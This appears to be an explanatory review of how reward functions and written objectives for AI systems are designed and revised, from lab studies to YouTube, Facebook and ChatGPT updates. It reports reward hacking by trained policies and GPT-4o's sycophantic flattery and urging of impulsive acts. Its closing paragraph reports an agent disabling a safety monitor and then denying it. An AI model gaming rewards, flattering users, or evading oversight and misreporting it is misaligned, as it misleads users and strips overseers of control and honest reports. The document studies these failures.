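This assumes that people follow the instruction. If someone picks a trajectory because it keeps the mug upright, the program will attribute the choice to the neglected feature.

Merker and colleagues first ran simulations in which a robot arm carried a utensil near a stove or coffee near a laptop. Each scene had four relevant and four irrelevant features, and the simulated demonstrator neglected one or two of the relevant features. The researchers compared methods by the true reward of the trajectories that the learned reward ranked highest. Across the 20 combinations of scene and neglected features, the adjusted prior beat the standard method by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest gain, 30.8%, came after four questions in one of the stove combinations.

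In these simulations, when the demonstrator had neglected only one feature, the program's performance with explanations peaked after a few questions and then declined. The answers taught the program about that feature but not how to balance it against the others. Merker and colleagues suggest broadening the instruction as the program learns, but have not tested this.

Twelve people then took part in a user study with the coffee scene. Each tried the standard and adjusted priors, both with and without explanations. In each of the four conditions, they answered ten questions about a robot that had neglected the laptop and ten about one that had neglected the person nearby. The adjusted prior and the explanations each significantly improved the learned reward, and their combined effect was greater than the sum of their separate effects.

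Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and reduced participants' workload from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale, but participants did not significantly prefer the versions with explanations. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature, and another liked balancing the features without help.

This is good evidence that directing people's attention helps them communicate an objective they already know. The researchers told participants the four goals of the task and scored the results against their own reward function. They also simulated the faulty demonstrations and gave the program the exact feature that was neglected in them. Outside the laboratory, the program could identify the wrong feature, and in the simulations the method started at a disadvantage when it treated a well-taught feature as neglected.

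### Comparing whole groups of behaviour

A program can show people all of an agent's recent behaviours and let them choose which to compare, instead of choosing each question for them. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025) built a dashboard that arranges these behaviours in a circular chart, with similar ones next to each other. The user selects two groups, watches the clips, moves any that don't belong and picks the better group. Lines on the chart show past comparisons and suggest new ones.

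The program turns each answer into several pairs. If one group has eight clips and the other five, it creates eight pairs and uses every clip at least once. Using all 40 possible pairs often left the agent stuck with a mediocre policy.

Ten people with at least a year's experience of reinforcement learning used both the dashboard and ordinary paired comparisons to teach a simulated one-legged robot to move to the right. They spent 21 minutes giving feedback with each method. The dashboard produced 86.7% more preferences, partly because the program counts one decision about two groups as several preferences. The share of preferences that contradicted the true reward was 10.8% with the dashboard and 12.8% with paired comparisons.

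The average reward of the trained robots was 60.9% higher with the dashboard, but Kompatscher and colleagues could not claim that the difference was statistically significant because they had only ten participants. The headline gain of 60% in the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence's announcement, *Better AI models by incorporating user feedback into training*, is therefore less certain than it looks. In simulations, the dashboard's approach gave significantly better results than paired comparisons, but not when both methods had the same number of preferences.

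Participants liked having an overview and more control, but found the dashboard harder to use. The participant who used it to train the best robot in the study called it more mentally demanding than paired comparisons. Over a longer period, this extra effort might cancel out some of the gain in speed. Kompatscher and colleagues recommend showing fewer than 200 behaviours at a time, so the design would not suit a language model with a vast range of possible responses.

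### Helping people work out what they want

In the coffee and one-legged robot studies, the researchers told participants what the agent should do. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, instead asked people to decide for themselves what counts as good behaviour. Their system, Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment, works in four steps:

1. It shows the user a few varied examples of the agent's behaviour, and the user explains what is right or wrong with each.
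2. A language model guesses which considerations the user is relying on and suggests others. The user responds, and can go back and explain the first examples again.
3. The system asks about the example it is least sure how to classify.
4. The language model uses the whole conversation to judge new behaviour, and so acts as that user's personal reward model.

In the first study, 21 people judged whether an agent picking apples on a small grid was respectful to its neighbours. The conversation took 16 minutes on average. Participants then labelled 50 more examples, and the researchers used 20 of these to test the reward models. They measured balanced accuracy, which gives respectful and disrespectful behaviour equal weight, so guessing scores 50%.

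The full system scored 68%, compared with 59% for a version that left out the reflective conversation. Separate neural networks, each trained on 30 labels from one person, also scored 59%. A single network trained on everyone's labels scored 48%, no better than guessing, because people meant different things by respect. Between them, participants used 12 considerations, such as whether the agent stayed in its own orchard or cleared up rubbish before taking apples. Only one pair of participants relied on exactly the same ones.

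In the second study, nine people said what a self-driving car should do in an unavoidable accident. The conversation raised accuracy from 53% to 65%. People agreed more than in the first study, and a network trained on everyone's labels reached 77%. Personal reward models therefore seem most useful when people disagree and each can provide only a few examples.

Several participants in the first study said in interviews that their idea of respect had changed during the session, partly because of the language model's suggestions. This makes the improvement harder to interpret. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024), a longer account of the same studies, reports that the simpler version used only what people said before reflecting. But everyone labelled the test examples after reflecting, so if the conversation changed someone's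 mind, the simpler version had to predict their new opinions from explanations they gave before the change.

Changes in participants' views are unlikely to explain the whole gain. Only one of the nine people in the second study revised their explanations, compared with seven of the 21 in the first, yet the gain was at least as large. The conversation may also have helped by giving the language model more information about views that hadn't changed. Researchers could separate these effects by having participants label examples before and after the conversation.

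For people who are undecided, a conversation like this before training might settle some questions that would otherwise require later revisions. Blair and colleagues did not train any agents on the resulting reward models. They suggest alternating between conversation and training so that people could respond to what their own agent does.

### Teaching people to fit the formula

Most of these methods use a formula for how people choose, and people may not follow it. Researchers usually look for a better formula, but Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to change how people answer in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*.

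Participants compared short clips of a delivery vehicle on a grid. In one version of the task, each move subtracts 1 point, each coin adds 1, and reaching the destination adds 50. Suppose the vehicle starts both clips five moves from its destination. In clip A, it makes three moves away and collects three coins, for a return, or total score, of 0. In clip B, it makes three moves towards the destination and collects nothing, for a return of −3. Someone who judges by return should prefer A.

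Someone who judges by regret, which measures how far each clip falls short of the best possible play, should prefer B. After clip B, the vehicle can still reach 45, the best total possible from the start, but after clip A it can reach only 42. With the usual logistic formula, the return model predicts that 95% of people will choose A, while the regret model predicts 95% will choose B.

The researchers tried three ways of moving people's answers towards one model or the other. The first was to show people each clip's return or regret. Their answers moved significantly closer to the corresponding model and generally produced better reward functions. This shows that people's answers can be influenced, but the method is impractical because it requires the true reward to be known already.

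In the second, they taught people to calculate return or regret before answering. Both groups followed their assigned model significantly more closely than an untrained group. The rewards learned from the regret group's answers were also better, but those learned from the return group's were comparatively poor, so following a model more closely doesn't guarantee better learned rewards.

Training in regret also stopped having an effect when people had to apply it to a different game with different rewards, while training in return still had an effect. People trained in regret reported more difficulty concentrating, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect they were tired from learning a demanding calculation and then a new game. Developers who train raters once and then move them between tasks might have the same problem.

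The third and simplest method changed the wording of the question. This moved answers towards both models, but the effect was significant only for some models in some settings.

One objection to these methods is that they shape the preferences they are supposed to measure. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they want to change how people express their preferences, not what people want. They also point out that no way of asking is neutral. They cite experiments in which people changed their answers when they believed they were training an AI, and suggest thinking of human feedback as a kind of survey, whose results depend on how the questions are designed.

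This is a reasonable defence when people already know what they want and only need a clearer way to express it. But the experiments can't show that the methods leave people's preferences unchanged, because the researchers gave every participant a reward function to use. Someone who is still deciding how much they care about coins might adopt the view that the training implies. Researchers could test this by building some agents from the answers of people who had the training and others from the answers of people who hadn't, then asking both groups which agent they prefer.

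## Studies of designers revising reward functions

Designers who write a reward function by hand usually revise it by trial and error. When Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), 92% said they had designed their latest reward function this way.

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers on driving agents and asked some of the researchers how they had chosen their rewards. All eight teams that described their process had adjusted the reward by hand until the agent drove well enough.

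### What trial and error missed in driving

Knox and colleagues checked the finished reward functions by comparing two imaginary cases, one where the car crashes halfway to its destination and one where it stays parked. They could calculate the total reward in both cases for nine reward functions, and the crash earned more reward than staying parked under seven of them.

They also worked out how rarely a car would have to crash before driving it earned more than leaving it parked. Suppose a parked car earns 0, a completed trip earns 10 and a crash halfway earns −90. Driving breaks even when nine trips in ten succeed. If trips are 10 kilometres long, that means one crash every 95 kilometres. None of the nine reward functions required safer driving than the researchers' estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17. The strictest would have accepted a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as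 that. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where ordinary safety standards don't apply.)

Knox and colleagues found no blatant loopholes, such as rewards that a car could collect repeatedly by circling. They suspect that designers had spotted these during training and removed them by trial and error. A weak crash penalty is easier to miss, because a car that rarely crashes in the simulator may behave much the same whether the penalty is weak or strong.

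A weak penalty can make training easier, since an unskilled agent facing a heavy penalty may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting low and raising the penalty to its true value as the agent improves. This is a form of reward shaping, the practice of adding rewards that guide learning instead of measuring the outcome. At least 13 of the 19 papers used shaping. One penalised every lane change, which would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian. Of the papers Knox and colleagues studied most closely, none that used shaping explicitly separated it from the true reward.

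They consider trial and error appropriate for adjusting shaping rewards, and acceptable when watching the agent has changed the designer's understanding of the task. They object to redefining the task until a particular algorithm does well on it, because the reward may then fail in untested situations. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no comprehensive method for validating driving rewards apart from these manual checks, and considers at least one of them impractical in a domain as complex as driving.

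### Overfitting a reward to an algorithm

Booth and colleagues studied the consequences of designing rewards by trial and error, using a small game called Hungry Thirsty. An agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It is hungry on every step unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only when it is at the food and not thirsty. On each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. An episode lasts 200 steps, and the true score is the number of steps on which the agent isn't hungry.

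The designer sets four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A reward of 1 when the agent isn't hungry and 0 otherwise matches the true score exactly, but a bonus for not being thirsty can help the agent learn sooner that water matters.

A reward function is overfitted if it beats an alternative with the designer's algorithm and settings but does worse than that alternative across a wider range of algorithms and settings. To see how common this might be, Booth and colleagues tested 5,196 reward functions, training ten agents with each. They then changed one setting, such as the discount factor, and repeated the training. The new ranking of reward functions had little in common with the original. Between discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, the rank correlation was 0.07 (1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones). A reward function that beat another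 at 0.99 had only about a 54% chance of also beating it at 0.8.

Changing the algorithm had a similar effect on 107 reward functions written by people. In the most extreme case, agents kept hunger away for an average of 232,055 steps during training with one algorithm and 107 steps with another. When the researchers repeated this test with 30 new agents per algorithm, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000. The gap was still large, but the decrease suggests that chance explains some of the disagreement between the rankings, since the original test used only ten agents per reward.

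### Thirty experts and a simple task

Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people design rewards for Hungry Thirsty. Most were PhD students, and all had studied or used reinforcement learning. In a one-hour session, each participant chose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings. The designers of the ten best agents earned a bonus. Participants tried an average of 4.1 reward functions.

Of the 30 designers, 53% submitted a reward function that failed to encode the task. A reward function failed if, in at least one layout of food and water, the best policy under it earned a lower true score than the agent could have achieved.

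One participant's reward function gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for being only hungry or only thirsty, and 1 for being neither. Each number looks sensible by itself. A simplified calculation of how they add up assumes that the agent has just drunk and becomes thirsty again after the average of ten steps.

| | Food 3 steps from water | Food 9 steps from water |
|---|---|---|
| Walk to the food, hungry | 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 | 9 × 0.5 = 4.5 |
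| Eat until thirsty | 7 × 1 = 7 | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| Walk back, hungry and thirsty | 3 × −0.05 = −0.15 | 9 × −0.05 = −0.45 |
| Total for the trip | 8.35 | 5.05 |
| Total for staying at the water instead | 13 × 0.5 = 6.5 | 19 × 0.5 = 9.5 |

The agent earns more by going to eat when the food is close, but if the food is far away, it earns more by standing at the water and never eating. Lowering the reward for being hungry but not thirsty from 0.5 to 0 would fix this, because the long trip would then earn 0.55 and staying at the water would earn nothing.

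Most participants (83%) chose reward values by judging how good each state was, and only 30% mentioned how rewards accumulate. The participant whose reward appears in the table remarked during the session that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water, but still didn't avoid the problem.

The participants knew the true score, so they were clear about what they wanted. They could also watch their agents and revise their reward functions. But the food and water moved each time they trained a new agent, so someone who trained four agents saw at most four of the 12 possible layouts. In the easiest layouts, 83% of the final rewards were valid, compared with 47% in the hardest. He and Dragan's method of proposing revealing scenes might have helped.

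Booth and colleagues also report that 15 (68%) of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easiest layouts met the definition of overfitting. With a standard algorithm, one participant's earlier reward kept hunger away for about 138,000 steps, but the reward they submitted did so for only about 1,000.

The criterion for overfitting was fairly easy to meet. A participant counted as overfitting if any of their discarded rewards clearly beat the final one with any of three standard algorithms, so someone with three discarded rewards had nine chances to qualify. The researchers also didn't compare the rewards using each participant's own algorithm and settings. The results therefore don't show that the final reward was better under those conditions, and some participants may have made their reward worse rather than overfitting it.

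### People who change their standards while judging

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) studied people who had to work out their own measure of success, which had been fixed in Hungry Thirsty. Nine professionals who build products with language models tested a tool for checking a model's output automatically. In the standard task, a model had to pick out and describe up to three well-known names from each of 100 tweets. Participants marked outputs as good or bad and chose criteria, and the tool looked for automatic checks that agreed with their marks.

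Participants' criteria changed as they worked, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them, for example, began by rejecting any output that contained something other than a proper noun, then decided it was enough for most entries to be proper nouns. Another participant was unsure whether the model should list "Nike" when the tweet contained only the hashtag #Nike, and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

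Several participants went back to correct marks they had given under an old standard. One did the opposite, twice marking an output as bad only to match earlier marks. A program trained on those marks would have learned a standard this person no longer held.

Shankar and colleagues conclude that people cannot completely determine their criteria before they judge outputs. They doubt that more time would have helped participants settle their criteria, because participants were adapting them to the model's outputs. These conclusions go somewhat beyond the evidence, which comes from nine people who spent at most 40 minutes on a task that most of them had not chosen. It is also unclear whether the participants who relaxed the proper-noun rule had discovered what they wanted or lowered their standards to suit the model.

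The study is still evidence against trying to write a complete objective without looking at outputs, but it is weaker evidence against careful preparation that includes examples. A designer could collect sample outputs, judge them and settle the criteria before training begins. The two participants who judged outputs before choosing criteria found it very useful, and at least one other wished the tool had required it. However, training may later produce behaviour unlike any of the samples, and new kinds of failure led participants to add criteria.

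### One round of Eureka

In Booth and colleagues' survey, 89% of the experts considered their own reward functions suboptimal. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) cite this figure in *Eureka*, where they have a language model, GPT-4, write the reward functions instead.

In the first round, GPT-4 receives a description of the task and the simulator's source code, and writes 16 reward functions. The program trains a policy on each one and scores the policy with a fitness function that measures, for example, whether an object reached its target. It keeps the reward function that led to the highest score. It then summarizes how the fitness score and each part of that reward changed during training, which makes it easier to spot, for instance, a part that never rose. GPT-4 uses the summary to write 16 new versions for the next round. With five rounds per run and five runs per task, the program tries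 400 reward functions for each task.

Ma and colleagues give an example of such revisions for a robot hand that has to turn an object to a target angle. The first version added the distance between the object and the nearest fingertip to the reward, so the reward was higher when the hand stayed away. A revision corrected this obvious mistake by replacing the distance with e^(−10 × distance), which is 1 at contact and falls to 0.37 at a distance of 0.1.

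Another revision added a penalty for spinning the object faster than a speed of 0.5:

penalty = e^(−5 × (speed − 0.5))

The penalty shrinks as the object spins faster, from close to 1 just above the limit to 0.007 at a speed of 1.5. This is presumably the reverse of what was intended, since the code calls it "angular velocity penalty". The program selects rewards by the fitness of the trained policy, so it can keep a mistake like this as long as the policy scores well.

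Eureka's rewards beat those written by experts on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks. Revision contributed to this, since two rounds of 16 rewards gave better results than a single round of 32. Removing the detailed summaries lowered the average score on one group of tasks by 28.6%. Eureka had advantages over the experts, because it selected its rewards with the same fitness function the researchers used to judge them and made many more attempts than a person would. But the training settings had been tuned to suit the experts' rewards.

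### Adding human judgement

A fitness function can also leave out things people care about. Ma and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to run, replacing the automatic summary with a person's written comments. They then showed 20 people videos of this agent and of one trained on Eureka's best automatic reward. A large majority preferred the agent trained with human comments, which ran a little slower but had a steadier gait that looked safer.

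*Text2Reward* (2023) also lets people comment in ordinary language. Someone watches a video of the trained agent and describes what is wrong, and a language model rewrites the reward code. This raised success rates and helped clear up ambiguous instructions. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes REvolve, which is intended for tasks such as driving, where good behaviour is hard to measure. People watch pairs of videos and pick the better one, and the program uses their choices to give each reward function a rating like a chess player's. It keeps several groups of reward functions, and a new one is added to a group only if its rating is at least the group's average. The comparisons determine which reward code survives, whereas in Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' reward repair they correct the reward directly.

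A model that can interpret video may be able to do some of this watching. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) presents RDA, a system that breaks an instruction into smaller steps, watches the trained agent attempt them and describes what went wrong. In one task, a humanoid had to walk up to a package, stand behind it, maintain contact and push it to a target. Under an early policy, the humanoid succeeded every time by leaning on the package with its torso. RDA detected that the hands were barely touching the package and rewrote the reward to multiply forward progress by the contact score of whichever hand was touching less. If one hand scores 0.9 and the other 0.1, pushing earns a tenth of its former reward.

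Over the following rounds, the policy's score for following the instruction rose from 0.30 to 0.68. Eureka reached only 0.28 on this task because its feedback consisted of numbers and didn't show the robot's behaviour, so a package thrown to the target counted as delivered. These scores came from another language model, GPT-4.1, rather than from people. The instruction also didn't mention hands; RDA added that requirement when it broke the task into steps. It is a reasonable reading of "maintain contact", but Lee and colleagues did not report asking anyone whether pushing with the torso would have been acceptable.

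### Six methods under the same conditions

These methods are hard to compare across papers because each paper uses its own tasks, models and amount of training. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, published in October 2026, compared six of the methods on 21 simulated robot tasks. Each search ran for five rounds, and all but one method trained eight policies per round.

REvolve did best overall, although RDA beat it on the humanoid tasks. None of the remaining methods was consistently better than the others. The benchmark used an automated version of REvolve that ranked rewards by a program's score, so its results are not evidence that REvolve's human judgements helped.

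The researchers also switched 30 design choices on and off, including ways of prompting the language model, training the policy and selecting rewards. Only four clearly helped:

- judging each reward by the version of the policy that had earned the most of that reward during training, not by the last version
- summarising the feedback before giving it to the language model
- ranking rewards by task success
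- letting the language model see the last four turns of its history

If none of the 30 choices had a real effect, an average of fewer than one would pass this test by chance. Four passed, so most of their effects are probably real, though one might not be.

Later rounds added less than earlier ones. Most of the rewards were weighted sums, and the language model tended to adjust the weights instead of trying a different structure. The researchers also tested whether several rounds were better than one by splitting 16 rewards into anything from one round of 16 to 16 rounds of one. The split made little difference on seven of ten tasks. On the other three, which involved opening a drawer, inserting a peg and placing an object, a single round did worst. Feedback between rounds therefore seems to help mainly on tasks that a language model doesn't solve at the first attempt. Because a language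 model can write 16 rewards at once, the result is weak evidence about a person who writes one at a time.

### High scores for strange behaviour

Two of the researchers then rated 257 video clips of the trained agents without knowing which method had produced them. Their ratings of whether the agent had completed the task correlated well with the benchmark on simple tasks with a robot arm (0.78), but less well on tasks that involved helping a patient (0.36) and on tasks with humanoids (0.26).

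The benchmark's own reward for the humanoid tasks was easy to exploit. Nine of the 67 humanoid policies earned at least 75% of it, and the raters considered all nine unnatural. Some flailed wildly when they were supposed to walk or crawl. To check whether training was the cause, the researchers wrote two simple policies by hand, one that hopped facing backwards and one that rocked in place. These earned about as much, so the problem was the benchmark's reward. Both raters had helped to write the paper, but few people would likely call backwards hopping a normal walk.

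Watching the agent on video also has limits. Force doesn't show up clearly, and one policy that scored well for scratching a patient's itch pressed on the arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. On these tasks, the raters' completion scores were higher than the benchmark's, partly because the raters often couldn't see whether the tool was touching the right place.

A model that judges video may be worse than people at telling good policies from very good ones. On high-scoring clips, the model's ratings differed from the benchmark's by about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.23 for the human raters. If that holds generally, a method like RDA would lose reliable feedback once its policies became good.

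### Correcting errors or fitting the test

Whether repeated revision corrects errors depends largely on who or what judges each round. RDA's change to the pushing reward and the comments that steadied Eureka's runner addressed faults that the success score had not detected. When a fixed score determines which reward is kept, each additional attempt is also another chance to exploit a flaw in that score. Suppose each new reward independently has a 5% chance of producing a policy that exploits such a flaw and outscores every policy that doesn't. The chance of ending with such a policy is then 34% after eight attempts and 87% after 40.

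Some evidence suggests that automated revision makes rewards better for training without making them describe the task more faithfully. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested four methods on ten robot-arm tasks and measured how far each round's best reward was from the reward that came with the benchmark. Between the first round and the last, the distance fell significantly in one of the 40 combinations of method and task and rose significantly in ten, so higher scores didn't come from recovering the benchmark's reward. Moving away from that reward isn't necessarily a bad sign, since the humanoid results show that a benchmark's reward can itself be wrong.

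Designers can detect some overfitting by setting aside tests that they don't use for revisions. The researchers in the October 2026 study refined their design procedure by trying 24 versions on four tasks. The two resulting procedures still ranked first and second when the researchers left those four tasks out of the comparison. Participants in the Hungry Thirsty study could likewise have set aside a few layouts or a second algorithm.

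Tests of this kind don't help if the score itself is wrong. A humanoid that hops backwards would also earn a high reward in a new setting if the same formula were used. Someone has to notice the hopping and change the formula. Knox and colleagues would accept that revision because it follows from a better understanding of the task. But a designer who can change the formula can also relax the standard until the current agent passes. Writing down the reason for each change before retraining would at least make it easier for someone else to tell whether the designer had corrected the formula or relaxed the standard.

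## Objectives revised after deployment

Companies that run video feeds and chatbots also rewrite objectives, often while millions of people are using the system. They rarely publish the formulas, so outsiders depend on company statements, leaked documents and a few experiments.

### From clicks to watch time to surveys

Recommender systems, which choose the videos or posts each user sees, have the longest public record of changes to their objectives after deployment. Cristos Goodrow, a vice-president of engineering at YouTube, describes the company's changes in *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021). YouTube first ranked videos by how likely people were to click on them, but people can click on a video and find it isn't what they wanted. In 2012 the company added watch time, the number of minutes people spend on a video, and views immediately fell by 20%.

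People can also spend hours on videos they later regret watching. YouTube therefore asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts their watch time as "valued" only if they give it four or five. Most viewers never answer a survey, so the company trained a model that predicts the ratings they would have given and plays the same role as a reward model in RLHF.

Each change added something the previous measure had left out, much as the updating remedy in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommendation model requires. The drop in views is believable because it made YouTube look worse by its old measure. But the account comes from the company itself, and outsiders can't check whether viewers ended up more satisfied.

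### Facebook's change of goal in 2018

In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that the goal of Facebook's product teams would change from finding relevant content to encouraging "meaningful social interactions". He expected people to spend less time on the site but to value that time more. Internal documents published by the *Wall Street Journal* in September 2021 suggest that Facebook also wanted to reverse a decline in comments and other activity.

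According to the newspaper, the new formula gave a post 1 point for a like, 5 for an emoji reaction or a plain reshare, and 30 for a substantial comment. It scored angry and friendly comments alike, so a post with 20 likes and ten long, angry comments would score 320, while a post with 100 likes would score 100.

Facebook's own researchers warned in the documents that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage because it now reached more people. One Polish party's social media team estimated that negative posts had risen from 50% to 80% of its output. Facebook replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the platform existed. Both statements could be true, and the party's explanation for its change is only its own impression.

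*Reshares on social media amplify political news but do not detectably affect beliefs or opinions* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that tested part of the dispute during the 2020 US election. The experiment removed reshared posts from some users' Facebook feeds for three months. Those users saw much less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes did not change detectably. The academics ran the study jointly with Meta, Facebook's owner, so it was not fully independent. The study also couldn't detect the effect that worried the Polish party, because politicians write for everyone's feed and would not change their posts for the few users in the experiment.

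Facebook's change to the weight of its angry-face reaction was a smaller revision with clearer results. In 2017 the company began counting every emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes. Its data scientists confirmed in 2019 that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, the *Washington Post* reported in October 2021. In September 2020 Facebook cut the angry face's weight to zero. Its own analysis found that users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and were as active as before.

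### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI revises ChatGPT through repeated rounds of training. During reinforcement learning, it scores each response with several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The update also changed how the model used memories of past chats and gave it fresher data.

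The result was sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that the model praised almost any idea, however impractical or harmful. The model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI believes that the changes, each of which had looked beneficial separately, together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. Suppose, for example, that the main signal scores a candid answer 3 points higher than a flattering one, and that two changes each add 2 points to the flattering answer's score. With either change alone, the candid answer still leads by 1 point, but with both, the flattering answer leads by 1 point. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and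 did not report any experiment that removed one change at a time.

The update's scores on OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but they were mostly worried about tone, and none of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI followed the users' feedback and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

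The trial with users was unlikely to settle the matter. OpenAI says these trials look at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, so the company was judging the model partly by the feedback it had just started rewarding. A control group does little to correct for a flawed measure. The misled raters in Wen and colleagues' study likewise approved more of the answers without getting better ones.

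OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday, users' reactions and internal monitoring had made the problem clear. That night the company edited the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Neither step required a new reward.

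OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction and to let them choose among several default personalities. The programmer Simon Willison found this account "relatively thin" but welcomed the more detailed one OpenAI published on 2 May, which he compared to a good report on a service outage (Willison, 2025). In the second account, OpenAI committed to testing for sycophancy before each launch, letting behaviour problems block a launch even when user trials look good, and announcing small updates as well.

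This episode complicates the case for ongoing revision, because a revision caused the fault. OpenAI's written description of good behaviour already discouraged sycophancy, so the company didn't need users to tell it what it wanted. A test based on that document might have caught the problem before release. Even so, users' complaints helped expose within days a problem that the company's preparations had missed.

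Sycophancy has also persisted after the promised fixes. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* reports that OpenAI updated GPT-6 for people on its cheaper plans on 29 October 2026, partly to reduce overly flattering language.

### A reward for goblins

In 2026 OpenAI traced its model's odd habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to a reward. After the company released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, a safety researcher asked colleagues to include "goblin" and "gremlin" in an analysis of the model's language. Tech Edition's *ChatGPT develops a goblin obsession after OpenAI tweaks personality settings* reports that mentions of goblins had risen by 175% and of gremlins by 52%.

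Most of ChatGPT's goblin mentions came from "Nerdy", one of its optional personalities. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, which made goblins about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in others. A reward signal used to train this personality had scored answers that mentioned such creatures higher than otherwise similar answers that didn't.

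The habit then spread to responses in other styles. Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us* explains that developers may reuse a model's outputs as examples or comparisons in later training, which passes on whatever an earlier reward encouraged. Removing the reward therefore wasn't enough. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* says the company retired Nerdy in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data.

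GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less often after the Nerdy personality was retired. GPT-5.5 never had that personality, but it had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. Wolf and colleagues saw something similar in simulation, where a policy already trained on the old reward model still had problems after the reward model was corrected.

This case is useful because the harm was trivial, so nobody had strong reasons to hide the details, and because anyone could count the words. Overconfident medical advice might spread in the same way if a reward slightly favoured it, but there would be no telltale word to search for.

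### Revising a written objective

Laboratories also revise the documents that describe how their models should behave. OpenAI published its first Model Spec in 2024. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* and its later announcements describe the main recent revisions:

| Date | Main changes |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | Rules for agents that act in the world, such as staying within an agreed scope; a new top level of rules that nobody can override in a conversation |
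| October 2025 | Guidance on delusions, mania and emotional reliance on the model |
| December 2025 | Principles for users aged 13 to 17 |
| August 2026 | Clearer guidance on false premises and on the model's limits; removal of advice meant for older models |
| October 2026 | Reorganisation around five values; new guidance on context and oversight; removal of most style rules |

Some of these revisions followed from new products, such as agents, and others from uses that OpenAI had not expected. Few look like corrections of a plain mistake. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said that people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year earlier. Even careful authors could hardly have weighed that use properly in an objective written before 2025.

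According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose a change to the Model Spec, and staff from many departments approve the final text. Dozens of people have written parts of it. Outsiders can send criticism but have no vote.

The five values in the October 2026 version are faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Under the new text, the model should consider what a person might want after reflection, and may raise it with them, but should not treat its prediction as the person's decision. This is one answer to the problem of changing preferences that Carroll and colleagues describe. It leaves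 the choice with the person, though the model can still influence them through which considerations it raises.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions line by line and found them similar in philosophy and practice. Mowshowitz welcomed the new version's section requiring the model to support oversight, correction and shutdown, but regretted the loss of sections such as "love humanity", which OpenAI had classed as style. Mowshowitz also complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about hard cases.

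### How the text reaches the model

Rewriting the Spec doesn't by itself change the model. OpenAI describes the Spec as written mainly for people, and as usually up to three months ahead of what its models do. The company trains its models to follow the Spec and tests whether they do, but training can't cover every situation and sometimes teaches the opposite of what the Spec requires. Newer models comply more closely in these tests. OpenAI believes most of that improvement is real, though a small part comes from judging older models by rules written after their training.

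Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, notes that a week before OpenAI published the Spec's section on oversight, it reported an incident in which an OpenAI agent took out a safety monitor and afterwards denied it. OpenAI acknowledged that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec and said it was testing new training methods.

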